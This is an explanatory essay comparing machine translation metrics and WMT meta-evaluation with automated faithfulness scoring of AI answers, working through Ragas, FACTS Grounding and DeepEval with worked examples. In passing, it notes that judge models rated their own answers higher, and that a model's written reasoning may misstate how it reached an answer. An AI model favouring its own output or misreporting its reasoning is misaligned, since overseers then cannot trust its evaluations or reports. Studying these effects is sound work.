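# What the history of machine translation metrics teaches about automated faithfulness scoring

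## Translation metrics and faithfulness scores in outline

An automated faithfulness score estimates how far the source text supports the claims in an AI system's answer. A second language model usually produces the score. Companies that use language models to summarise records or answer questions from documents want these scores because people cannot check every answer. Machine translation, the automatic conversion of text from one language into another, had too few human checkers much earlier. Its researchers have scored translation systems automatically since 2002 and have tested those scores against human judgment every year since 2007. The field therefore has a long public record of how well an automatic score can replace a careful human reader.

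### Scoring a translation

A team building a translation system changes it constantly and needs to know whether each change made the translations better or worse. Asking bilingual readers to go through a few thousand sentences every time would be slow and expensive, so teams use a *metric*, an automatic procedure that gives a text or a system a quality score. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) describes metrics as a proxy for human evaluation that gives developers immediate feedback, and as the main figure researchers report for the quality of their systems.

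The metric that made this routine is BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002. BLEU needs a *reference*, a human translation of the same source sentence, and it measures how many of the word sequences in the machine's output also occur in that reference. Take a medical instruction that a human translator rendered as "The patient should stop taking the tablets today", and for which the system produced "The patient should keep taking the tablets today". Both sentences have eight words. Seven of the output's eight single words occur in the reference, as do five of its seven pairs of neighbouring words, three of its six runs of three, and one of its five runs of four. BLEU multiplies the four fractions together and takes the fourth root, which is their geometric mean:

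(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = (1/16)^(1/4) = 0.5

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so this output has a BLEU score of 50.

BLEU includes a brevity penalty because very short outputs would otherwise score too high. For example, every word sequence in the fragment "The patient should stop" occurs in the reference, so the fragment would score 100 on matching alone. If the output has *c* words and the reference has a larger number *r*, BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c); otherwise there is no penalty. The fragment has four words and the reference has eight, so the factor is e^(1 − 8/4), about 0.37, and the score drops to 37.

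This arithmetic doesn't depend on meaning. The output above reverses the instruction and still gets 50. "Today the patient must come off the pills" would be a good translation, but it shares only one word pair with the reference and no run of three words, so the product is zero (some implementations adjust the counts to avoid this). BLEU is meant for whole test sets, where the software pools the counts from all sentences before computing the fractions, and some of this unevenness averages out. It is also meant to use several references, which leaves more room for different wordings. Mathur and colleagues note that in recent years researchers have in practice used just one.

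Some later metrics still relied on surface matching. TER, from 2006, counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. The chrF metric, from 2015, compares sequences of characters instead of words, so a different word ending is penalized less. Neither replaced BLEU. Mathur and colleagues observed in 2020 that other metrics had beaten BLEU in every yearly comparison, but researchers still treated it as the standard.

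Trained metrics learn from human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of the two families most relevant here. COMET-22 converts the source, the translation and the reference into numerical representations and uses them to predict the score a person would give. Its developers trained it mostly on ratings that the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collected from 2017 to 2019. MetricX-25, from Google, makes the same kind of prediction with a much larger model, Gemma 3 12B, and ratings from 2015 to 2023. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, uses the source and the translation but no reference, which translation researchers call *quality estimation*.

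The latest step is the *judge*, a language model prompted or trained to score another model's output. A judge may need no training on translation ratings. In the 2025 comparison, Lavie and colleagues sent one standard prompt, without worked examples, to 12 general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The baselines that WMT (2026) planned for its latest round range from BLEU to GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes one entrant in that round, which prompts GPT-5.4 to rate each passage without requiring it to identify any error or justify the rating.

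### Testing the metrics

A metric is useful only to the extent that it agrees with competent readers. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) call measuring this agreement *meta-evaluation*, because it assesses metrics rather than translations. WMT has organised it since 2007 as a shared task, an open competition on common data. The organisers collect human ratings of many systems' translations of the same texts. The competing metrics score those translations, and the organisers compute how closely each metric's scores follow the human ratings.

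In 2025 this meant 16 language pairs, around 20 translation systems for each pair, and 48 automatic scorers. The organisers compare metrics with human raters at two levels. At the *system level*, they check whether a metric, averaged over many outputs, ranks whole translation systems in the same order as the human raters do. At the *segment level*, they check whether, among several translations of one passage, the metric gives higher scores to the ones that people preferred.

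A metric can do well at the system level and poorly at the segment level. Across the 14 language pairs with references, GPT-4.1 had the highest system-level agreement of any scorer, at 0.849 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement, while BLEU scored 0.770. On the separate segment-level measure, GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 and BLEU 0.543. The top three metrics at that level were chrF and two other reference-based metrics, none of them trained on human ratings. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't claim to explain it. They point out that the 2025 source texts were deliberately difficult, that the passages were longer and fewer than before, and that the languages were more varied. One year's ranking is weak evidence about judges in general, especially since the models have changed.

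The shared task also has an adversarial part. Participants called "breakers" write examples that they expect current metrics to score wrongly, the other teams run their metrics on them, and the breakers analyse the results (WMT, 2026). These challenge sets cover kinds of mistakes that may hardly ever occur in ordinary test data.

### What faithfulness means

*Faithfulness*, which many developers call groundedness, is the degree to which the source text given to a system supports the claims in its answer. An *unsupported claim* is one that the source text does not back. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the claims are true. Suppose a reporter writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1932. A summary that repeats the reporter's date is faithful but false. If the summarising model silently corrects the date, the summary becomes true but, on that point, unfaithful.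 People tend to use "hallucination" for both false and unfaithful claims, so a low hallucination rate may mean that answers are accurate or only that they match their sources.

Research on model reasoning uses the word "faithfulness" in another sense. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. To test this, a researcher might plant a hint in the prompt, see that the answer changes, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The researcher is comparing a text with a process inside the model, so there need not be a source document. A model could summarise a contract without making any unsupported claims and still give a misleading account of why it chose the clauses it did.

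Developers score faithfulness wherever a model is supposed to write from a particular text. Summarisation is the simplest case, because the source is the document being summarised. In retrieval-augmented generation, which many company chatbots and search assistants use, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and the model then answers from those. The retrieved passages are the source, so if the search returns the wrong ones, an answer can be entirely faithful and still be useless to the person who asked.

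Clinical note-taking tools draft a record from a recorded consultation. The transcript is the source, and an unsupported claim might be an allergy or a physical examination that nobody mentioned. Legal research tools answer questions with citations to cases and statutes. A case can be real and correctly cited but still not support the proposition it is cited for. In all these settings, the usual procedure is to split the answer into separate claims and have a judge check each one against the source.

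### How far the two tasks resemble each other

Both fields use an automatic score as a proxy for a careful person's judgment, and in both a language model now often produces that score. Quality estimation is the closest translation counterpart to faithfulness scoring because both judge an output against its source without a reference answer, whereas BLEU requires a human reference translation. A quality estimation judge scores a translation given the source passage, and a faithfulness judge scores an answer given the source document. Some of the errors are also the same, since a translation system that adds a sentence with no basis in the original has produced an unsupported claim.

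A translation, though, should carry over everything in the source, whereas a summary leaves most of it out on purpose. A single well-supported sentence can be a completely faithful answer drawn from a hundred-page report, but a translation of the report that stopped after one sentence would be worthless.

Translation quality is also a matter of degree. For most language pairs in 2025, WMT's raters marked each translation on a slider from 0 to 100, with "broken", "flawed", "good" and "perfect" as guide points. Whether a source supports a claim is closer to a yes-or-no question. For example, a patient either mentioned a penicillin allergy or did not.

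That contrast is less sharp than it was, because WMT (2026) introduced a task in which systems judge whether a translated passage is free of errors, yes or no. The aim is to find passages that a publisher could use without further human work. A passage qualifies if its human score is at least 85 and the annotators marked no error in it. The organisers warn that the cutoff of 85 depends on how people did the annotation, and that participants should not apply it to other scores without checking. Garland and Berger could not know how the new annotations would differ from the older ones they used for development, so they chose a prompt whose results changed little as the cutoff moved, rather than one with the best result at a single cutoff.

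People also sometimes disagree about which translations are free of errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that in near-perfect translations several paragraphs long, annotators frequently disagreed about whether a subtle imperfection counted as a minor error. The judgments of one model tested, Qwen3.5-397B, about which passages were error-free matched the human annotators' judgments better than the annotators' matched each other's. People probably disagree in a similar way about whether a source supports a claim. If a source states that a trial found no serious side effects, some readers would accept "the drug is safe" as a paraphrase, but a pharmacologist might well not.

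The more serious difference may be how people use the scores. Translation developers mostly want to know which of two systems is better, and WMT's main tests evaluate metrics on how well they identify the better one. The measures that Lavie and colleagues used in 2025 depend on how a metric orders systems and translations, so a metric that marked every translation ten points too high would score just as well. A hospital deciding whether to let automatic drafts into patient records needs to know how often the drafts contain an unsupported claim. Suppose a judge catches half of the faulty drafts and never flags a sound one. If one system produces 4 faulty drafts in 100 and another produces 2, the judge will report rates of about 2 and 1 per cent, which correctly identifies the better system but gives the hospital only half the true rate for each.

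## How a faithfulness score is computed

Most faithfulness scoring involves splitting an answer into claims, finding the source text that bears on each one, having a judge label each claim, and averaging the labels. *Ragas* (Es, James et al., 2023) described a version of this procedure for retrieval-augmented generation, and the open-source toolkit released with the paper still uses that version. The same formula appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

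### The Ragas formula

Ragas uses two prompts. The first gives a language model the question and the answer and tells it to write one or more short statements for each sentence of the answer. The second gives the model the source passages and the list of statements. For each statement the model writes a brief explanation and then a yes or a no, depending on whether the passages support it. The score is

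F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the model labelled as supported.

Suppose a woman asks a hospital's assistant about her mother's stay, and the assistant answers from the discharge letter. The letter mentions amoxicillin, an antibiotic, but gives no dose. The answer contains five claims:

1. The patient had pneumonia.
2. A chest X-ray confirmed the pneumonia.
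3. Her doctors prescribed amoxicillin.
4. The dose is 1,000 mg three times a day.
5. She went home on Thursday.

The letter supports every claim except the fourth, so F = 4/5 = 0.8.

Es and colleagues tried the method on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one answer using the page's introduction and another from memory, and two annotators decided which was more faithful to the page. The Ragas score was higher for the annotators' choice in 95 per cent of pairs. Agreement fell to 72 per cent when they had ChatGPT rate each whole answer from 0 to 10, and to 54 per cent, close to chance, when they had it pick the better answer. Splitting clearly helped that model. But the pages covered events after its training data ended, so many of the answers from memory were probably wrong in obvious ways, and the test is little guide to how well the score would detect a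 single invented dose in an otherwise good answer.

### Other procedures

A small trained classifier can do the labelling more cheaply than a general-purpose language model. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker with 770 million parameters, trained on realistic factual errors that GPT-4 helped to construct. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost, although GPT-4 is now a much weaker standard than it was in 2024. The *Faithfulness* page in Ragas' current documentation offers a similar classifier from the company Vectara as an option for the labelling step. AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses a trained model. It splits a long source into chunks, scores each sentence of the answer against every chunk, and averages the sentences' best scores. These checkers are the nearest equivalent of COMET and MetricX in translation, except that MiniCheck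 was trained on manufactured errors instead of human ratings.

FActScore, also from 2023, breaks biographies into "atomic facts" and checks them against outside evidence, originally Wikipedia. It therefore estimates truth, as far as it can be checked against Wikipedia, rather than faithfulness. More recent checkers of this type work on harder material, and *DeepFact* (2026) presents one for the long reports that AI research agents write. On the paper's own benchmark, this checker was 83.4 per cent accurate, almost 25 points ahead of the best traditional fact-checker.

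Other procedures give one verdict on the whole answer. The best documented is Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 1,719 requests, each about a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments). A judge reads the document, the request and the answer, and passes the answer only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so the amoxicillin answer fails. A system's score from one judge is the percentage of its answers that pass, and the benchmark averages the scores from several judges.

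An answer could pass by being vague. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, answered with the statement that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The financial report supports that statement, but it is useless to the person asking. The benchmark therefore has a relevance filter, in which the judges also decide whether the answer addresses the request. An answer that doesn't counts as a failure. In the first version, an answer failed the filter only if all three judges rejected it. The filter lowered systems' scores by 1 to 5 per cent and moved the top-ranked model to second place. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced version 2, which keeps the same requests and the filter but replaces the original judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

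### Splitting the answer

Language models seldom misstate an answer when they split it into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its researchers manually checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. All but one were true to the answer, and the model had missed only three claims. Thirteen of the 410 made no sense on their own, usually because of an unclear reference such as a pronoun. A judge that sees only "It should stop after two weeks" can't tell which treatment "it" is. A claim can also lose a condition and still make sense on its own. If a splitter shortens "patients with kidney disease should take half the dose" to "patients should take half the dose", the judge may mark the answer down for advice it didn't contain.

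The number of claims is much less stable. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) had six models extract factual claims from articles, and the average ranged from 14 claims per article for Gemma-27b to 22 for GPT-4o. The denominator of the Ragas formula therefore depends on which model splits the text. In the amoxicillin answer, a coarser splitter might keep the drug and its dose together as one claim, giving four claims, one of them unsupported, and a score of 0.75. A finer splitter might produce ten claims from the same answer by adding some like "the patient was ill" and "amoxicillin is a medicine", which would raise the score to 0.9 even though the invented dose is still there. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives "2025 is a date" as an example of the filler that very fine splitting produces.

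Coarse splitting carries the opposite risk, because a judge may pass a long sentence that is mostly right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) split sentences that people had labelled faithful into smaller claims, checked them by hand, and found that some of the sentences contained unsupported claims.

The wording of the splitting prompt also matters. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that when each system kept its own prompt, the prompts alone produced gaps of up to 0.14 on a 0-to-1 measure of claim extraction quality. The experiment did not compute faithfulness scores from the extracted claims.

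*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measured how the choice of claim extractor affects the final score. Six language models explained strategy decisions in Formula 1 races, and software checked each claim against timing data. Santillana then rescored the same explanations with different extractors, leaving the checking unchanged. The old and new scores of individual explanations had a correlation of 0.82 when a second language model extracted the claims, but only 0.50 when a simple pattern-matching program did. The ranking of the six models was more stable, staying identical with the second language model and similar with the pattern matcher. A developer could therefore still use the scores to compare systems, but someone who wants to send every answer below 0.9 to a human reviewer would send different answers depending on the extractor.

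### Finding the evidence and deciding what counts as support

Ragas has no separate search step. The labelling prompt contains all the passages that the system retrieved, and the judge has to find the relevant sentence itself. This is reasonable for a few paragraphs, but Es and colleagues warn that language models often make poor use of information in the middle of longer sources. Jacovi and colleagues add that many specialised factuality classifiers can only take in short texts, which is one reason they used general-purpose models as judges.

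Cutting the source into chunks gets around the length limit but can separate facts that belong together. Suppose page 1 of a patient's record lists warfarin, a blood thinner, among her medicines, and page 9 says that she must stop all blood thinners before surgery. Together the pages support the claim "she must stop taking warfarin before surgery", but neither does alone, so a checker that looks for the single best chunk may reject it. MiniCheck's training examples include claims that combine information from several sentences, which should help when those sentences fall within the text the checker can read at once. Some FACTS Grounding prompts have the judge quote the passage that supports each sentence, so a person can at least see what the verdict is based on.

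Once the judge has the right passage, it still has to decide how much inference to allow. This decision is easy to miss, as an example in the Ragas documentation shows. The answer gives the date of the first Super Bowl, and the source gives the same date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game". The answer scores 1.0, which is sensible because both names refer to the same game. But the source never mentions the Super Bowl, so the judge must have used outside knowledge. One of the FACTS Grounding prompts forbids the judge to use world knowledge unless it is "truly trivial", and a judge following it strictly might reject the claim. Either policy would do for sports trivia, but in medicine, a judge that uses outside knowledge to fill gaps will sometimes pass a claim because it is generally true, even though it is not in the patient's record.

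Small changes in the strength of a claim are also hard to score. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models reference material that covered only parts of a question and told them to answer only from that material. The models rarely invented facts. Most of their remaining errors overstated the material: "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became "no". Mohammadi also found these cases hard to judge when labelling a sample by hand.

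Some sentences should perhaps not count as claims. FACTS Grounding's sentence-level prompts have a separate label for opinions, greetings and other text that needs no evidence. Mohammadi ran a recent version of Ragas on 20 answers, and all of them scored below 1, including five that he had judged free of unsupported claims. Ragas had counted advice, arithmetic on figures from the source, and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported statements. Mohammadi does not call this a flaw, since Ragas measures whether an answer stays within its source, but he considers the score unsuitable where the right response is to withhold an answer.

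DeepEval, another evaluation toolkit, has a metric with the same name but a more lenient rule. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used it to score answers to 250 biomedical questions. The model's average faithfulness was about 0.90 when it had passages to work from, whichever search method supplied them, and 0.978 when it had none. Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval penalises contradictions of the source, and with no source there was nothing to contradict. The invented amoxicillin dose would not lower the score under this rule, because the letter gives no dose for it to contradict. The same answer could therefore get 1.0 from DeepEval, 0.8 from Ragas and a fail from FACTS Grounding, even if all three judges made no mistakes.

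### Choosing the judge and the prompt

Google's researchers published unusually full results on how much the prompt matters. For the first version of FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on 402 answers that people had labelled. For the second version, Cheng and colleagues compared the old prompt with a slightly modified one on 320 labelled answers. The GPT-5 percentages below follow from the precision and recall they report.

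| Judge and prompt | Ungrounded answers it passed | Grounded answers it failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, template from a short-question benchmark | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, label each sentence | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, label each sentence, then double-check | 18% | 39% |
| GPT-5, original prompt | 72% | 7% |
| GPT-5, modified prompt | 32% | 27% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 judged different answers, so their rows are not comparable with each other, but within each model only the prompt's wording changed. With the modified prompt, GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers, up from 19, but it also rejected 69 of the 252 sound answers, up from 18. In the first experiment, judges prompted for a single verdict on the whole answer passed between 73 and 95 per cent of the ungrounded answers, depending on the judge.

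Plain accuracy would have been a poor measure for choosing between these prompts, because 87 per cent of the answers in the test were grounded. GPT-4o still scored 84 per cent accuracy with the template that passed 98 per cent of ungrounded answers. Both teams instead chose their prompts by macro-F1, which gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight. Even so, the prompts they chose for the three original judges passed between 32 and 56 per cent of ungrounded answers.

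Changing the judge model has effects of a similar size. On the private half of the first benchmark, the Gemini 1.5 Pro judge passed 75 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, and the GPT-4o judge passed 51 per cent of them. Mohammadi used two judges to score the same set of answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku itself flagged an added unsupported claim in 25 per cent of the parts that the source covered, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 56 per cent. Haiku's apparent lead over a small Llama model also disappeared when Sonnet was the judge. This was a pilot with 30 cases, and the original lead was only just statistically significant.

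Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, scored four question-answering pipelines with Ragas, once with GPT-5.1 as the judge and once with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the judge changed the scores but not the order of the pipelines. Judges agreed much less on single answers. When Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 examples under the same instructions as GPT-5.1, the correlation between their scores was only 0.44. Levy and colleagues therefore treat the scores as approximate and base their main conclusions on rankings.

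A panel of judges is the usual remedy, partly because models tend to favour their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that judge models rated their own answers 3.23 per cent higher on average. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) compared three single judges with their majority vote. The vote often did better, but the best single judge beat it on one set of questions, and the leaderboard kept a single judge to save money. Averaging across a panel can cancel out its members' individual preferences, but not an error they all make, such as passing a claim because it sounds plausible.

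### Averaging the labels

The last step discards information that a hospital would want. Suppose the letter now includes the amoxicillin dose and the assistant reports it correctly, but the assistant says the patient went home on Thursday when the letter gives Friday. One claim in five is again unsupported, so the score is again 0.8. A wrong dose might harm the daughter's mother, which makes it a more serious error than a wrong weekday. The Ragas formula counts claims without weighting them by what could happen if someone believed them.

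Averaging over many answers also hides how the unsupported claims are distributed. If 100 answers of five claims each have a mean faithfulness of 0.98, ten of the 500 claims are unsupported. Those ten could be spread over ten answers, or they could all be in two answers that the assistant made up entirely.

Under the FACTS Grounding rule, one unsupported claim fails the answer, so the pass rate would be 90 per cent in the first case and 98 per cent in the second. Zhang and colleagues describe this rule as taking the minimum of the labels instead of the mean. For a summary of three sentences with one error, the mean is 0.67 and the minimum is 0. Under the minimum, a wrong weekday still counts as much as a wrong dose, since either one fails the answer.

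A score that fails an answer if any claim is flagged is more sensitive to the judge's mistakes than the mean is. If a judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of supported claims, independently of one another, a completely faithful answer with five claims will fail with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With 20 claims, the probability is 64 per cent. The mean would be about 0.95 in both cases. An error rate of 5 per cent may be optimistic for small judges. When Zhang and colleagues tested five open-weight models on single sentences, the best disagreed with a human annotator on 10 to 14 per cent of sentences, depending on the benchmark.

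A developer could instead weight each claim by how much harm an error in it might do, much as human annotators in translation weight errors by severity. If the dose counts for 10 and each of the other four claims for 1, the answer with the invented dose scores 4/14, or 0.29, and the answer with the wrong weekday scores 13/14, or 0.93. But someone has to choose the weights, and a pharmacist and a hospital administrator might choose quite different ones.

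## How a metric is checked against human judgment

Developers who split, label and average in different ways will get different scores for the same answer, and only a comparison with human judgments can show which score is better. A metric can agree with human judgments at the system level but not at the segment level, because averaging cancels many of its errors on individual passages.

### Four chatbots and a poor judge

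Suppose four chatbots each answer 100 questions from a set of documents, and careful readers find unsupported claims in 10, 20, 30 and 40 of their answers, respectively. An automated judge labels the same answers. It flags half of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the sound ones.

| Chatbot | Faulty answers | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
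| A | 10 | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| C | 30 | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 18 | 38 |

The judge's totals put the chatbots in the right order, but its labels for individual answers are poor. Only 50 of its 140 flags fall on faulty answers, and it passes the other 50 faulty answers. Its labels match the readers' on 260 of the 400 answers, or 65 per cent, while a rule that passed every answer would match them on 300, or 75 per cent.

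The ranking survives because of some simple algebra. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of unsupported outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of supported outputs that it passes. If a share *p* of a system's answers is faulty, the share that the judge flags will on average be

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

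This is a straight line in *p*, with a slope of 0.2 here. It slopes upward whenever sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, which only requires that the judge flag faulty answers more often than sound ones. With enough answers, even a weak judge will rank systems correctly if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system.

An automated judge can label most answers correctly and still rank two systems in the wrong order if it makes more errors on one system than on the other. Suppose two chatbots give 10 and 12 faulty answers in 100. The judge labels all of the first chatbot's answers correctly but misses five of the second's faulty ones, perhaps because that chatbot writes more confidently. The judge is right about 195 of 200 answers, yet it reports 10 faulty answers for the better chatbot and 7 for the worse one. When the systems are closer in quality, a smaller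 bias can reverse their ranking.

### Measuring agreement on whole systems

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) traces the measures that WMT has used since 2007. Several changes fixed one problem and brought back another.

Until 2013 WMT used Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the systems. A metric that swapped two almost equal systems lost as much as one that swapped two very different ones. In 2014 WMT therefore moved to Pearson's *r*, which uses the scores themselves. If system *i* has metric score *mᵢ* and human score *hᵢ*, and *m̄* and *h̄* are the averages over all systems, then

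r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²)

The result is 1 if the metric scores rise in a straight line with the human scores, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if the metric scores fall in a straight line as the human scores rise.

One unusually bad system can dominate this calculation. Suppose five systems have human scores of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 20, and a metric gives them 83, 82, 81, 80 and 20. The metric ranks the four good systems exactly backwards, but *r* is 0.997 because almost all the variation comes from the fifth system. Mathur and colleagues documented this outlier effect in WMT's own data in 2020, and it was part of the reason for the next change.

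In 2021 WMT adopted pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs for which the metric and the human raters prefer the same system, which is the comparison developers mostly need. In the example there are ten pairs, and the metric is right only about the four that include the bad system, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.4. Kendall's τ, which WMT had reported alongside *r* the year before, contains the same information on a different scale. It is the share of pairs on which the two agree minus the share on which they disagree, so without ties

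τ = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1

and here τ is −0.2.

Pairwise accuracy also ignores how far apart the systems are. If two systems are practically equal and the human raters prefer one by chance, a metric that scores the other higher gets no credit for that pair. The measure is coarse because 14 systems form 91 pairs, which allows only 92 possible values, and most metrics fall in a narrow part of that range. On the 2022 English–German data, 21 metrics had only 11 distinct values among them.

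Thompson and colleagues proposed *soft pairwise accuracy* to deal with both problems. For each pair of systems it compares how confident the human ratings and the metric scores are that one is better. The procedure randomly swaps the two systems' scores passage by passage, recomputes the difference between their averages, and does this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that favour the first system by at least as much as the real data do. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that the data can't separate them. The procedure runs once on the human scores and once on the metric's, and

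soft pairwise accuracy = the average over all pairs of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

If the human p-value is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55, ordinary pairwise accuracy gives 0 for the pair and the soft version gives 0.90. If the human ratings show a clear difference (p = 0.01) and the metric scores the right system only slightly higher (p = 0.45), the ordinary version gives 1 and the soft version gives 0.56. The judge in the chatbot example would also score lower on the soft version, because its totals of 32 to 38 flags are in the right order but too close together to show a clear difference. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent gives it a soft pairwise accuracy of about 0.71 instead of 1.

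Thompson and colleagues could not test directly whether soft pairwise accuracy ranks metrics better than ordinary pairwise accuracy, because nobody knows the true ranking. They tested its stability instead. When they left out some of the translation systems, the ranking of metrics changed less under soft pairwise accuracy than under the ordinary version. The soft version also yielded 31 per cent more statistically significant differences between metrics. Stability is desirable, but a stable measure could still be slightly wrong. The calculation also treats a system's score as the average of its segment scores, which is incorrect for BLEU.

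### Measuring agreement on single passages

People often give two translations of the same passage the same score, although two systems almost never have exactly the same average. A metric that scores to six decimal places hardly ever produces such ties. Earlier segment-level versions of Kendall's τ gave metrics no credit for correctly predicting a tie, which made it hard to fairly compare metrics that often produce ties with metrics that almost never do.

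WMT now uses a form of pairwise accuracy that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed in 2023. A metric is right about a pair of translations if it orders them as the human rater did, or if both call them equal:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

*Tie calibration* then gives each metric a margin and treats any two scores within it as equal. It chooses the margin that maximizes the metric's accuracy. Suppose a rater gives three translations 90, 90 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.83, 0.82 and 0.61. Without a margin, the metric is right about two of the three pairs, but a margin of 0.02 makes the first two scores a tie, so it is right about all three.

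A margin can only turn differences in score into ties, so if a judge gives 85 to two translations that a person scored 81 and 88, no margin will recover the difference.

WMT also compares only translations of the same passage. Otherwise a metric could gain credit for recognising that some passages are harder to translate than others, even if it couldn't tell a good translation from a bad one. The restriction makes sense for choosing between translations, but it means the measure doesn't test whether a score of 80 means the same thing on two different passages, which a filter with a single cutoff depends on.

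The same metrics can change places from one check to another. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, checked three metrics that need no reference against WMT's 2025 human ratings for seven language pairs:

| Metric | Pearson's r, best-rated translations only | Kendall's τ, whole systems | Pairwise accuracy, single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.495 | 0.29 | 58.3% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.071 | 0.17 | 56.6% |
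| xCOMET-XL | 0.166 | 0.12 | 55.9% |

xCOMET is ahead of CometKiwi in the first column and behind it in the other two. Even MetricX's τ of 0.29 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of only about 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. On a separate pool of about 80,000 new translations, the three metrics agreed closely with one another, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87. Kanojia and colleagues attribute this to the metrics' shared ability to tell usable translations from broken ones, and not to any agreement about which usable ones are better. A panel of faithfulness judges could show the same kind of agreement on a test set that includes some very bad answers.

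### The 2024 and 2025 results

In 2024 WMT dropped Pearson's *r* and measured agreement with human judgment using soft pairwise accuracy for systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for segments. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for three language pairs. Metrics trained on human ratings did best. MetricX-24 and XCOMET were among the winners, with overall averages of about 0.72, compared with 0.608 for chrF and 0.589 for BLEU.

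The 2025 round used the same two measures on 16 language pairs and got a very different order. Its 48 scorers comprised nine baselines, 27 entries from participating teams, and the 12 general-purpose models that the organisers prompted themselves. Lavie and colleagues give averages for the 14 language pairs that had human references:

| Scorer | What it is | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
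| GPT-4.1 | prompted judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | judge using OpenAI's o3, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | prompted judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER-No-Ref | judge using OpenAI's o3, no reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | character overlap with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
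| MetricX-25 | trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | control that sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Judges rank highest at the system level, but at the segment level YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore outrank every judge. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare the output with the reference using numerical representations of words, so a synonym counts as a near match.

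Sentinel-src, one of the two controls, never sees the translation, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and can only be right about pairs that the human rater also tied. Its 0.193 is therefore roughly the share of tied pairs. Sentinel-cand, the other control, sees the translation but neither the source nor the reference, so it can judge whether the text reads well but not whether it is accurate. It still scored about 0.49 at the segment level, slightly higher than GPT-4.1, so a metric can reach that score without being able to check a translation against its source. Faithfulness benchmarks could use a similar control, a judge that sees the answer without the document. If it did nearly as well as the real judges, high scores on that benchmark would be weak evidence that a judge checks the answer against the document.

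Besides the harder texts and the wider range of languages, Lavie and colleagues considered whether the new system-level measure might have favoured the simple metrics. They recomputed the results with ordinary pairwise accuracy and got almost the same scores, so the choice of measure doesn't explain why the simple metrics did so well at the system level. They call for further analysis. Most of the results use only the first of two sets of human ratings, because the second arrived too late for a full analysis.

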